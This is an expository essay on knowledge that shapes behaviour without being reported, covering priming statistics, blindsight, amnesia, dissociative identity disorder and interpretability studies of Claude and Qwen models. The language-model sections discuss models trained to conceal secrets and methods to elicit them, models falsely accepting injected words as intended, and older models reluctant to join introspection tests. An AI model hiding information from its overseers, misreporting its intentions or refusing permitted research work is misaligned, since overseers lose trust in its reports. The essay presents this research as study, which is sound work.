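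Priming experiments often compare people's stated judgments with an indirect measure. In one by ten Brinke and colleagues, people watched videos of suspects and judged who was lying. They were right 49.6% of the time. They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" after a picture of a suspect flashed too briefly to see properly. They were faster when the suspect matched the word, for example when a liar appeared before "deceitful". The experimenters concluded that indirect measures detect lies more accurately than people's judgments.

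Testing that claim requires turning the reaction times into guesses. For each person, the analyst finds the median reaction time, guesses "match" for every faster trial and "mismatch" for every slower one, and counts how many guesses are right. When two researchers did this with the lie-detection data, the guesses were right 50.6% of the time. That was one percentage point better than people's own judgments, and the standard error of the difference was about 1.4 points.

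Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of an influential 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues. A number appeared for 42 milliseconds between strings of random letters, followed by a clearly visible number, and 24 volunteers had to say whether the visible one was above or below five. They answered 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five, a highly significant effect. Their sensitivity (d') was 0.26 when they were asked directly about the first number, and 0.25 when their reaction times were converted into guesses.

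Direct d' was also 0.2 to 0.3 in the original experiment, but it was not significant with six or seven people in each direct test. When Meyen and colleagues reduced their own data to seven people and 112 trials each, their direct result was no longer significant either, although d' was 0.31. They then estimated direct and indirect sensitivity for 15 influential studies and found hardly any in which indirect sensitivity was higher.

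Defenders have objected to splitting reaction times at the median because it discards information. Meyen and colleagues answer that the direct task discards information in the same way, because it forces a person who may have a graded impression to choose one of two answers.

Researchers who doubt unconscious priming can also read too much into a null result. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* applied the same conversion to earlier experiments with briefly shown words. In one experiment with 16 people, the d' was 0.087 for priming and 0.031 for direct judgments. The difference was not significant, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that the two are equal.

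The Ouija and pendulum experiments counted correct answers in both conditions, so they do not have this fault, but some of the hypnosis evidence does. Amnesic subjects produced forgotten words in free association, but that doesn't show that free association revealed more information than a recognition test would have.

### A stronger case for unconscious priming

Defenders of unconscious priming designed an experiment to meet most of these criticisms. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) showed people a small arrow for 12.5 milliseconds and then a larger arrow that masked it. In some blocks, people gave the direction of the large arrow as fast as they could. In others, they gave the direction of the small arrow without time pressure. The researchers varied the delay between the two arrows from 12.5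 to 75 milliseconds.

Only six people took part, but each completed at least 3,360 trials of each task, so the researchers could analyse each person's results separately. Participants practised until they could do the direct task perfectly on easy trials, where the second arrow came 300 milliseconds after the first. The researchers also included easy trials throughout the experiment to keep people from giving up.

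The researchers used Bayes factors, which can favour the absence of an effect as well as its presence. Suppose a study the size of the Ouija experiment had found no difference between the two kinds of answer. That result would be about 44 times as probable if movement had no advantage as if it had a 15-point advantage, but only 1.5 times as probable as if it had a 5-point advantage. In a significance test, the result would simply be non-significant, which would leave both possibilities open.

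Bayes factors also let researchers keep collecting data until the evidence is clear. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues decided beforehand to test each person until the Bayes factor was above 10 or below 0.1 for at least four of the six delays in both tasks.

At some delays between 25 and 50 milliseconds, three of the six people could not tell which way the small arrow pointed, but still responded faster when it matched the large one. The researchers converted reaction times into guesses, as Meyen and colleagues recommend. For every participant, this indirect measure was more sensitive than the direct one at one or more delays. Nobody was excluded for being too aware, so regression to the mean caused by selecting participants cannot explain this result.

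The experiment also gives a reason to doubt some older evidence. In the 2003 study it was based on, participants performed at chance on the direct task at every delay. In this experiment, after training, participants performed above chance as a group at every delay, though only barely at the shortest ones. The researchers cannot say which of their changes caused the difference, but lack of practice may have made people in earlier studies look less aware than they were.

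Their conclusion depends on the direct task being at least as sensitive to the arrow's direction as the indirect one. Someone might see a vague shape without knowing how to judge the direction from it. For example, a right-pointing arrow has more of its area on the right, and some people may learn to use that while others do not. People in the direct task also had to wait 600 milliseconds after the mask before answering, so a fleeting impression might have faded. In either case, the reaction times would contain more information about the direction than the answers, even though the person had briefly been aware of the arrow.

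### What further safeguards add

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, including whom they will exclude and what will count as being unaware. Otherwise they might try several tests of awareness and report the one that found no awareness, and Vadillo and colleagues point out that each extra test makes a false negative more likely. Olson and colleagues fixed their exclusion rules this way before comparing spoken and pendulum answers. But preregistration doesn't improve a weak test or give a study of 16 people more statistical power.

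In a multi-laboratory replication, several teams run the same procedure and pool their results. Hypnosis research particularly needs this. If 4% to 6% of people give a hidden report of pain, a team would have to screen roughly 440 people to find 22 of them, and about 3,900 to find 196. A single laboratory is unlikely to screen that many people for one experiment. Different laboratories also use different experimenters, so an effect that depends on one person's tone of voice or touch should appear in that person's laboratory and not in the others.

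Researchers who can't find many such subjects could follow Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues and test a few thoroughly. For instance, six people who give hidden reports could each do thousands of trials of the test with weak and strong pulses, but the results would not show how common any hidden knowledge is.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree in advance what result would count against each side. This would have helped in the dispute over what changing the instructions shows about the hidden observer. If the two sides had first agreed on a neutral wording and on how hidden ratings should respond to a change in the stimulus, neither could easily have explained away the result.

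Research on unconscious processing has taken a step towards joint experiments between researchers who disagree. In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and a large group of colleagues, including Meyen and Dienes, make ten recommendations for designing, analysing and reporting experiments, and list nine open issues. The group members have different theoretical backgrounds and developed their advice by discussing it with one another. Agreeing on methods makes it harder for either side to reject a result because of how the other obtained it.

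Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but argues that researchers would still disagree if everyone followed them, because the dispute is about the theoretical foundations of the field. His argument is convincing when the question is whether a person who guesses correctly was conscious of what they saw. It is easier to settle whether one response contains information that another lacks. Meyen and colleagues note that their comparison of sensitivities requires no assumption about which task measures consciousness.

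### Thousands of prompts from a few models

Researchers who study language models can easily collect thousands of answers, so they can usually make the random error from sampling answers very small. But the answers come in clusters, such as all the answers from one model, and results can differ widely between clusters. Suppose a researcher trains three models to keep one secret each, then uses 1,000 prompts per model to test an elicitation method, a procedure meant to make a model reveal information that it does not state when asked. The method works on 90% of prompts for one secret, 50% for another and 10% for the third.

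The average success rate is 50%. If the researcher treats the 3,000 answers as independent, the standard error of that average is less than one percentage point, which fairly describes how precisely the experiment measured those three models. But for estimating how well the method would work on a new secret, the sample is just three success rates. Their standard deviation is 40 points, so the standard error of their average is 23 points. With only three values, the 95% confidence interval extends about 99 points either side of the average, which covers every possible success rate.

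Survey statisticians have a formula for samples of this kind. If N answers come from groups of m answers each, they are worth as much as this number of independent answers:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of variation in the answers that comes from differences between groups. With 3,000 answers from three models and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 30. Doubling the number of prompts per model leaves it at about 30. If ρ is 1, meaning each model gives the same result every time, the effective sample size is three.

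An experiment's sample size depends on the claim it is meant to support. If researchers fine-tune 20 copies of one model, each with a different secret, they have a sample of 20 for claims about secrets but a sample of one for claims about language models in general. The same applies to concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern of a known concept to a model and test whether the model detects it. Repeating this 100 times with each of 50 concepts gives 5,000 answers, but only 50 concepts and one model. At temperature zero, repeating an identical prompt normally produces the same answer.

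Selecting answers can mislead AI researchers too. Suppose a model that conceals the user's gender gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether the user is a woman. A researcher might keep only the runs that produced "no" and search them for signs of the knowledge, as if the model had been unable to report it in those runs. But every run began with the same network, prompt and 40% probability of "yes", and random sampling determined which ones produced "no".

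Spreading the same number of prompts over more models gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate. If success rates differ between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 14 points when the prompts are divided between two models and about 5 points when they are divided among 20.

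## Knowledge without report after brain injury and in dissociative disorder

Unlike hypnotised subjects, patients with brain injuries lose sight or memory without anyone suggesting it, so demand characteristics explain less of what they do. Such patients are rare, but researchers can test a single patient thousands of times.

### Blindsight

The primary visual cortex receives most of the signals from the eyes. People who lose it on one side usually say they see nothing in the opposite half of their visual field. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one such patient, D.B., to guess about things in the half he could not see. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B. moved his eyes only roughly towards where a light had flashed, but he could point to it well, especially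 when it was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

G.Y., the most studied patient, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. In one experiment that Phillips describes, a black circle flashed three times during one of two short intervals, and G.Y. had to say which interval. When he knew where to expect the circle, he was right 98% of the time at one position and 97% at another. He reported being aware of it on 65% and 62% of trials. Even if he was right every time he reported awareness, he must have been right on 94% and 92% of the trials when he did not.

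### Whether blindsight is faint sight

Phillips argues that blindsight is faint conscious vision. On this view, patients use the same signal to guess and to report, but the signal is usually too unlike ordinary sight to meet their criterion for seeing.

G.Y.'s criterion was strict for yes/no answers. In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey compared his answers when he had to say whether a target was present with his answers when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. His criterion was close to neutral when he chose between intervals, but about two standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves when he answered yes or no. Someone with a d' of 1.5 and a yes/no criterion that strict would say yes on only 11% of trials with a target, but would choose the correct interval 86% of the time.

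For moving targets, nothing else was needed to explain the difference between G.Y.'s two kinds of answer. For stationary targets, his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no sensitivity predicted, which a strict criterion alone cannot produce. An unstable criterion can. If the criterion wanders from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, yes/no answers give too low a value:

apparent d' = d' / √(1 + s²)

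If s is 1, a true d' of 1.5 appears as 1.06. The wandering does not affect a choice between two intervals, because that choice requires no criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves, and it is consistent with how G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous ones.

Phillips also points out that patients report more when researchers ask differently. When Stoerig and Barth told G.Y. to press a key whenever he saw a spot of light, he pressed it almost only for spots in the intact part of his visual field. When they told him to press it whenever he was aware of something, he also pressed it for spots in much of the blind area.

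Other researchers replaced yes/no reports with a scale from no experience to clear experience. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called G.R., then found that her successful guesses seemed to reflect degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested another patient, S.L., with both kinds of report. According to Phillips, she had weak experiences on some trials she would have called guesses, and she scored at chance when she reported no experience.

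Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that S.L. performed at chance on four of the five tasks, although she reported awareness more than half the time. She therefore cannot have been aware of the features those tasks tested. They think patients often notice that something has appeared without being aware of what it is, and that this kind of experience cannot explain how patients tell one feature from another.

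But it could explain some of their choices. G.Y. could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but his score fell to 48% when he kept his eyes closed until the colour was on the screen. He seems to have been responding to the sudden appearance of the patch rather than its colour. When telling red from green, he said that red gave him a stronger feeling. A person could truthfully deny seeing any colour and still choose correctly by noticing how strong the feeling was. The report and the choice would then concern different features, as in Kahneman's example of the flickering square and diamond. The strength of a feeling is less useful for judging which way something moved, and G.Y. was almost perfect at that task in some conditions, but he often reported being aware of movement.

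Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment that matched G.Y.'s performance in the two halves of his visual field. Researchers showed weaker stimuli on his good side until he was equally accurate on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so general caution is unlikely to explain the difference in reported awareness. But his bets were less closely related to whether his answers were right on the blind side.

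Phillips replies that two people can perform equally well using different experiences. A colour-blind person can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can read it from the colour. G.Y. might apply a stricter criterion to an experience that hardly resembles sight. Michel and Lau object that after years of practice he should have learned to judge such experiences better. He also knew what researchers expected of a blindsight patient, which could have affected his reports, although they doubt it would have done so without also changing his bets.

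The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a standard for giving an answer. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before a person experiences anything. They note that neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, without causing anyone to hallucinate one. As evidence that perception can shift a measured criterion, they cite an experiment in which researchers unpredictably altered activity in the visual cortex of mice from one presentation to the next. The mice's readiness to respond rose or fell with little change in sensitivity, and too quickly for them to have adopted a new response policy. This makes a perceptual criterion plausible, but it does not establish that G.Y.'s reports reflected one.

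Both accounts can explain the same answers, but they differ on whether better questions would change those answers. If patients have an experience that they decline to call seeing, a suitable scale should reveal it, as one apparently did with G.R., whereas no wording could reveal an experience if the signal never reaches experience at all. The evidence favours Phillips's account for some patients but does not settle which account explains G.Y.'s responses to faint, stationary stimuli.

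More recent work has mostly found more awareness than the classic description suggests. *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024) describes a patient with damage to the visual cortex on both sides who could slowly detect coloured objects, especially red ones, and reported full awareness of the colour. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the visual pathway. All eight reported seeing or sensing something in the blind area at least occasionally, and four did so on more than 10% of trials. One of the other four rarely reported the stimuli but still responded to them with changes in pupil size, blinking or small eye movements. This could be a case of vision without report, but the patients did not have to guess when they had noticed nothing, so the experiment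 did not test for blindsight directly.

### Memory that shows only in use

Evidence from amnesia is harder to explain by a strict criterion. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he did not remember doing the task before.

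H.M. also took a test in which he saw sketchy fragments of a drawing, then more complete versions until he could name the object. Milner, Corkin and Teuber reported in 1968 that he made 48% fewer errors when he repeated the test an hour later. He did worse than people with normal memory, but the improvement showed that he had retained something from the first test.

Elizabeth Warrington and Weiskrantz used a similar method that year in *New method of testing long-term retention with special reference to amnesic patients*. Their patients learned to identify pictures and words from fewer fragments on later days. In an experiment published in 1970, amnesic patients did much worse than other people at recalling or recognising words from a list, but about as well at identifying the words from fragments.

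Whether amnesic patients perform as well as people with normal memory can depend on what they are trying to do, even when the cue is the same. In 1984, Graf, Squire and Mandler showed people a list of words and then the first three letters of each. When told to complete the letters with the first word that came to mind, amnesic patients produced as many of the listed words as people with normal memory. When told to use the letters to remember the list, the patients fell behind, because trying to remember helped people with normal memory but not them.

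The patients in these experiments might still have had a faint memory of the list. That explanation is less plausible for E.P., whose temporal lobes were badly damaged by a viral infection. On 42 tests of recognition memory for words, many of them forced choices, he averaged about 49% correct, where guessing gives 50%. People with normal memory averaged about 81%. With so many tests, his chance score is unlikely to be due to low statistical power. But Hamann and Squire found in 1997 that his priming was normal. If priming depended on the same memory as recognition, it should have been weaker in E.P. than in other people.

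### What a double dissociation adds

In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one ability and spares another. This can happen even when both abilities depend on the same thing, if one needs more of it. Suppose a memory's strength can range from 0 to 100, and recognition requires 60 while priming requires 20. An injury that reduces the strength from 80 to 40 would abolish recognition but spare priming.

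If priming simply needs less memory than recognition, a weaker memory could impair recognition and spare priming, but it could not do the reverse. This idea therefore cannot explain both a patient who shows priming but cannot recognise the words and another who recognises words but shows no priming. Researchers call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

Gabrieli and colleagues described the second kind of patient in 1995. M.S., who had lost much of the visual cortex on the right side, was as good as other people at recognising words he had read earlier. But unlike amnesic patients and most other people, he did not find a briefly flashed word easier to identify if he had already read it.

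Knowlton, Mangels and Squire found a similar contrast between groups in 1996. People had to predict rain or sunshine from cards that were only partly reliable guides. Amnesic patients improved normally but remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but did not learn to predict the weather.

A double dissociation does not prove that the brain has two separate stores of knowledge. In 2003, Kinder and Shanks reproduced both the amnesic pattern and M.S.'s pattern with a computer model that had a single memory. They imitated amnesia by making the model learn more slowly, and M.S.'s injury by degrading its visual input. Two tasks can use the same memory and still depend on different abilities for getting information in or out of it.

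Blindsight research also offers a double dissociation only if the patients' reports and choices concern the same feature. G.Y. could discriminate things without reporting awareness of them, while S.L. reported awareness of things she could not discriminate. But S.L. may have been aware only that something had appeared.

### Memory across identities

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have two or more identities that control their behaviour at different times. While in one identity, they often say they have no memory of what happened in another. This reported memory loss resembles the barrier in Hilgard's theory, but it does not require an experimenter's suggestion.

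In 2003, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested 31 patients with dissociative identity disorder and 50 people without it, half of whom simulated the disorder. Patients learned a list of words in one identity, switched to another that reported no knowledge of the list, and learned a second list. If they had lost access to the first list, it should not have interfered with their recall of the second, and they should not have been able to recognise words from the first. Twenty-one patients reported complete amnesia for the first learning session. Yet the patients did not differ from people who were not simulating on either recall or recognition.

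A later study by the group used a task in which people respond faster as they learn a repeating sequence. After switching identity, patients seemed to lose some of what they had learned. But simulators could produce the same pattern, so by Orne's reasoning the result could not show that the patients were amnesic.

In 2012 Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally used response times to test 11 patients with dissociative identity disorder on details of their own lives. They also tested 27 people without the disorder and 23 people simulating it. Participants pressed one key for a few target words they had learned and another key for all other words. Some of the other words were personal details that a patient knew in one identity but claimed not to know in the identity being tested. People tend to slow down when they have to give a familiar detail the same response as unfamiliar words. The patients'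 response times indicated that they recognised the details.

A true barrier would have prevented this transfer, at least for the material in these experiments. Deliberate lying does not fit the 2003 results well either, because a patient who wanted to seem amnesic could have claimed not to recognise any word from the first list. The patients may have sincerely believed they could not access memories that they then used. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally recommended that the definition of the disorder describe the amnesia as subjective.

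The response times cannot show that the patients were sincere, because a familiar detail could also slow down someone who was lying. In 2006 Huntjens and colleagues found that patients' answers on a multiple-choice test resembled those of simulators more than those of people who had never seen the material. So some patients may have been withholding what they knew.

Clinicians who regard the disorder as a response to trauma can argue that patients have no need to keep ordinary words and facts out of mind. Huntjens and colleagues allowed for this in 2003, suggesting that the amnesia might not extend to emotionally neutral material. The 2012 experiment used personal details, which are closer to what a patient might need to keep out of mind, but it did not test memories of trauma. Sociocognitive theorists, including Spanos, argue that patients learn from therapists and popular accounts to think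 of themselves as having several identities. Such patients would be expected to describe their memory as divided even if it was not. But a person whose disorder began with trauma could also mistakenly believe that their memory was divided, so the transfer of memory between identities does not settle what causes the disorder.

### How ordinary tasks reach the knowledge

People in these experiments mostly revealed their knowledge through deliberate responses. D.B. pointed, G.Y. chose between intervals, H.M. named drawings and Huntjens's patients picked out words. None of them had to be hypnotised or feel that a hand was moving by itself, and Huntjens's patients did not have to switch back to the identity that had learned the words. Posthypnotic amnesia partly fits this pattern. Subjects need a cue to recall the list, but they can recognise some of the forgotten words without it.

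A forced choice does not always reveal what a patient knows, however, as E.P.'s recognition scores show, and knowledge that appears on one task may not appear on another. Bayley, Frascino and Squire reported in 2005 that E.P. and another severely amnesic patient had learned which object was correct in each of eight pairs. Healthy people learn this within a few sessions, but the two patients took weeks. They became highly accurate, although they could not describe the task at the start of each session. Both patients failed when the researchers put all 16 objects together and asked them to sort the correct ones from the rest.

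G.Y. also had trouble using what he knew to avoid a pattern's location when asked to. Researchers showed him a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his blind area and asked where it was. With the clearest patterns, he was right 64% of the time. When they asked him to choose where it was not, he still chose the pattern's location 62% of the time. Phillips suggests that G.Y. picked the location with the stronger signal and would have switched only if he was sure he had seen the pattern. Whatever the reason, his errors showed that he had registered where the pattern was, even though they made him look as if he had misunderstood the task.

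## Whether a language model can use information it cannot report

The closest equivalent to blindsight or amnesia in a language model would be information that affects the model's output, that the model doesn't report whatever it is asked, and that nobody trained it to withhold. Models trained to keep secrets don't count, because their denials may come from that training, whereas nobody taught patients with blindsight or amnesia to deny what they could do. A fact that a model hasn't mentioned doesn't count either, since the model might report it if asked.

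### Finding words a model has not written

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked inside those models for the boundary between what they can and cannot put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a tiny change in the activations at an earlier layer would alter those at the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

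J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in earlier activations)

Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token a score. High-scoring tokens are those that such activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

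The averaging separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. Activity that represents a spider might raise the probability of "8" in a question about legs, but over many unrelated prompts it should mostly raise the probability of "spider". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

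The lens also gives each token a direction in the activations, which researchers can use to edit the activations. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how strongly the activations point in each direction and exchange the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. This swap changed the model's most probable answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried similar swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer that fitted the swapped-in concept became the most probable in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

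Typically, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of patterns that a few such directions can form. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

To test whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers first represented concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activations when a user asked about it and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the pattern lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the J-space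 from changing.

Part of this result follows from the lens's design, which selects directions for their effect on what the model says. It was less predictable that the same directions would carry the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. The other 93% of a concept's pattern may hold grammatical details or associations that nobody would ask about, so the result doesn't show that it holds facts the model cannot report.

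### The Spanish passage

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. For each task, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations on the words of the question.

After the swap, the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answer for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage, although the edit was supposed to make it treat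 the rest as French too.

The researchers repeated this with eight passages. The answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on almost every trial, while the answers to the other two barely changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. So finding a word in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

After the swap, the model's direct report conflicts with its behaviour on the same fact, which is a dissociation. But the researchers produced it by editing the model, which otherwise names Spanish correctly. In that respect, the experiment is more like a brain injury than a person's sincere denial of knowing something.

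They also edited only the question, so the passage remained in Spanish and the model could draw on its activations for that text as it wrote each new word. It could therefore have continued in Spanish without using any general representation of which language the passage was in. The experiment shows that naming a language and writing in it can depend on different information inside the model, but not that a model has information about the language that it cannot report.

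### A count the model uses before anyone asks

In a second experiment, which involved no editing, the model used information that did not appear in its J-space. The researchers showed it text with lines of a fixed width, which it could continue properly only by keeping track of how many characters a line held. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but in the example the researchers describe, the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt.

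When asked for the line length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model could also use the count for a new purpose. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered F, and the same swap changed the answer to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

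The model had therefore been using a count that was absent from its J-space, but one question was enough to make the count reportable. Asking directly did not work with D.B.'s blindsight or H.M.'s amnesia. The model's case is closer to that of a driver who adjusts their speed without thinking about it but can say how fast they are going when a passenger asks.

Information can also be in the J-space without appearing in the answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply for it with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for that option. The word could be an objection that the model didn't express, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have done so if asked.

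The closest case to information that a model cannot report comes from work by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues describe briefly. A model can represent a person's name or traits in one form while the text is discussing that person, and in another form after the text has moved on. The model can use only the first form to answer explicit questions about the person. To show that a model can use information it cannot report, researchers would also need a case where the second form guides the model's behaviour while the model answers the question wrongly.

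### What survives without the J-space

In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, to disrupt its reasoning more than its ability to state an answer.

Even with the most extensive removal, the model was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results it had written.

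Tasks with several steps may be more fragile, as recognition can need a stronger memory than priming does. If so, damage anywhere might affect them first. This explains the swaps less well, because they made the model give a specific different answer instead of just making it perform worse.

One experiment produced a pattern like G.Y.'s difficulty in avoiding the location of a stimulus. The model read a passage that implied a country, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name it using the information that remained. But when told to name a different country, the model gave the implied one about five times as often as it had before the removal.

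### How outside experts judged the study

Anthropic invited experts to comment on a draft and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory, which inspired the study. According to the theory, most brain processes run separately and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many processes at once, including speech.

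Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark and think the line-length experiment neatly shows information moving from automatic use to deliberate access. They also describe important differences between the model and the brain, where activity circulates and sustains itself instead of passing through layers in one direction.

They suggested several further experiments, including a version of Clark and Squire's blinking task. Anthropic's version used word sequences in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. This resembles the results in people with and without a gap, but regression to the mean can account for much of the human results, so the resemblance is weak evidence that people and the model work alike.

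Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims: that a model might have some representations it can report and reason with, a single connected stream of them, or a full workspace that serves specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the first claim but incomplete for the other two. The representations could have little in common beyond a connection to future words. The researchers remain highly uncertain whether these models have any subjective experience.

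Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how language models work internally, was convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. His group repeated several of the experiments on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts weakly affected what the model reported, and telling it to think about something moderately affected the lens's output. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because his group made mistakes or used a weaker model.

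His results also show why a successful swap can be hard to interpret. In the two-step questions, swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The questions may have been too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. If so, editing "France" would also edit "Paris", even if the model never worked out the country first. Anthropic's researchers had found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for their own model.

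The experiments Nanda lists do not include the Spanish passage, so that result rests on eight passages and Anthropic's own models. The lens is also incomplete. It has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A number missing from the lens's readings might still be present in the model in a form the lens cannot read. This is less worrying because swapping the number did not move the line breaks, but the model could still have used a count represented in a different way.

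### Asking a model to notice an injected concept

The swaps changed what a model reported about a passage or a choice, whereas Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could report a change to its own activations. He used a method called concept injection, which starts by finding the activation pattern for a concept. For capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations while it read text in all capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

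In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. A model can also detect a change by reading its own strange output, but here it reported the injection before writing anything that would reveal the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named concepts about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected them at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models on general release claimed to detect one.

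Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a hit rate of 20% gives a d' of about 1, and a lower false-alarm rate would give a higher d'. Like the cautious subject in the earlier worked example, the model should therefore be able to pick the injected trial out of a pair at least about 77% of the time, although it usually answers "no". Lindsey also found that versions of the models trained not to refuse requests did better than some older released models, which were reluctant to take part.

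Lindsey set four conditions for calling a report introspective. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not infer that state from its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state before reporting it. This last condition rules out cases where a researcher activates the concept of love, asks what the model is thinking about and gets "love" only because the injection made that word more likely. That effect alone is less likely to produce a correct answer to a yes-or-no question about whether anything was injected, but Lindsey acknowledges he did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly.

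Even a correct detection may come with invented details. Opus 4.1 described the capital-letters injection as too intense and as standing out unnaturally. The experiment could confirm that there was an injection and roughly what it was about, but not that the model had any basis for those descriptions.

The same method can also make a model claim an intention it never had. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in its next turn the model described the word as an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into its activations for the text before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's claim therefore depended on its earlier activations, as an introspective report should, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

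### When a document changes the answer

A later paper by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, suggests that a model that usually answers "no" can still have information that a different prompt brings out. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model designed mainly for programming. They injected one of nine concepts, such as cats, death or programming, while the model processed a first message and reply.

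They then removed the injection and asked whether the model had detected one. The model could draw on stored intermediate results from the first exchange, which the injection had altered. It could not infer what had happened from unusual wording, because the researchers had fixed the reply in advance. They measured the probability that its next word would be "yes", without letting it reason in writing first.

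They varied the background document that came before the question. One document explained how information passes through a model and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Another was meaningless filler of the same length, and a third was a poetic text about salience and attention. With the question worded accurately, the results were:

| Background document | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
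|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 1.5 |
| Informative | 0.8% | 39.9% | about 80 |
| Filler | 0.8% | 4.8% | about 6 |
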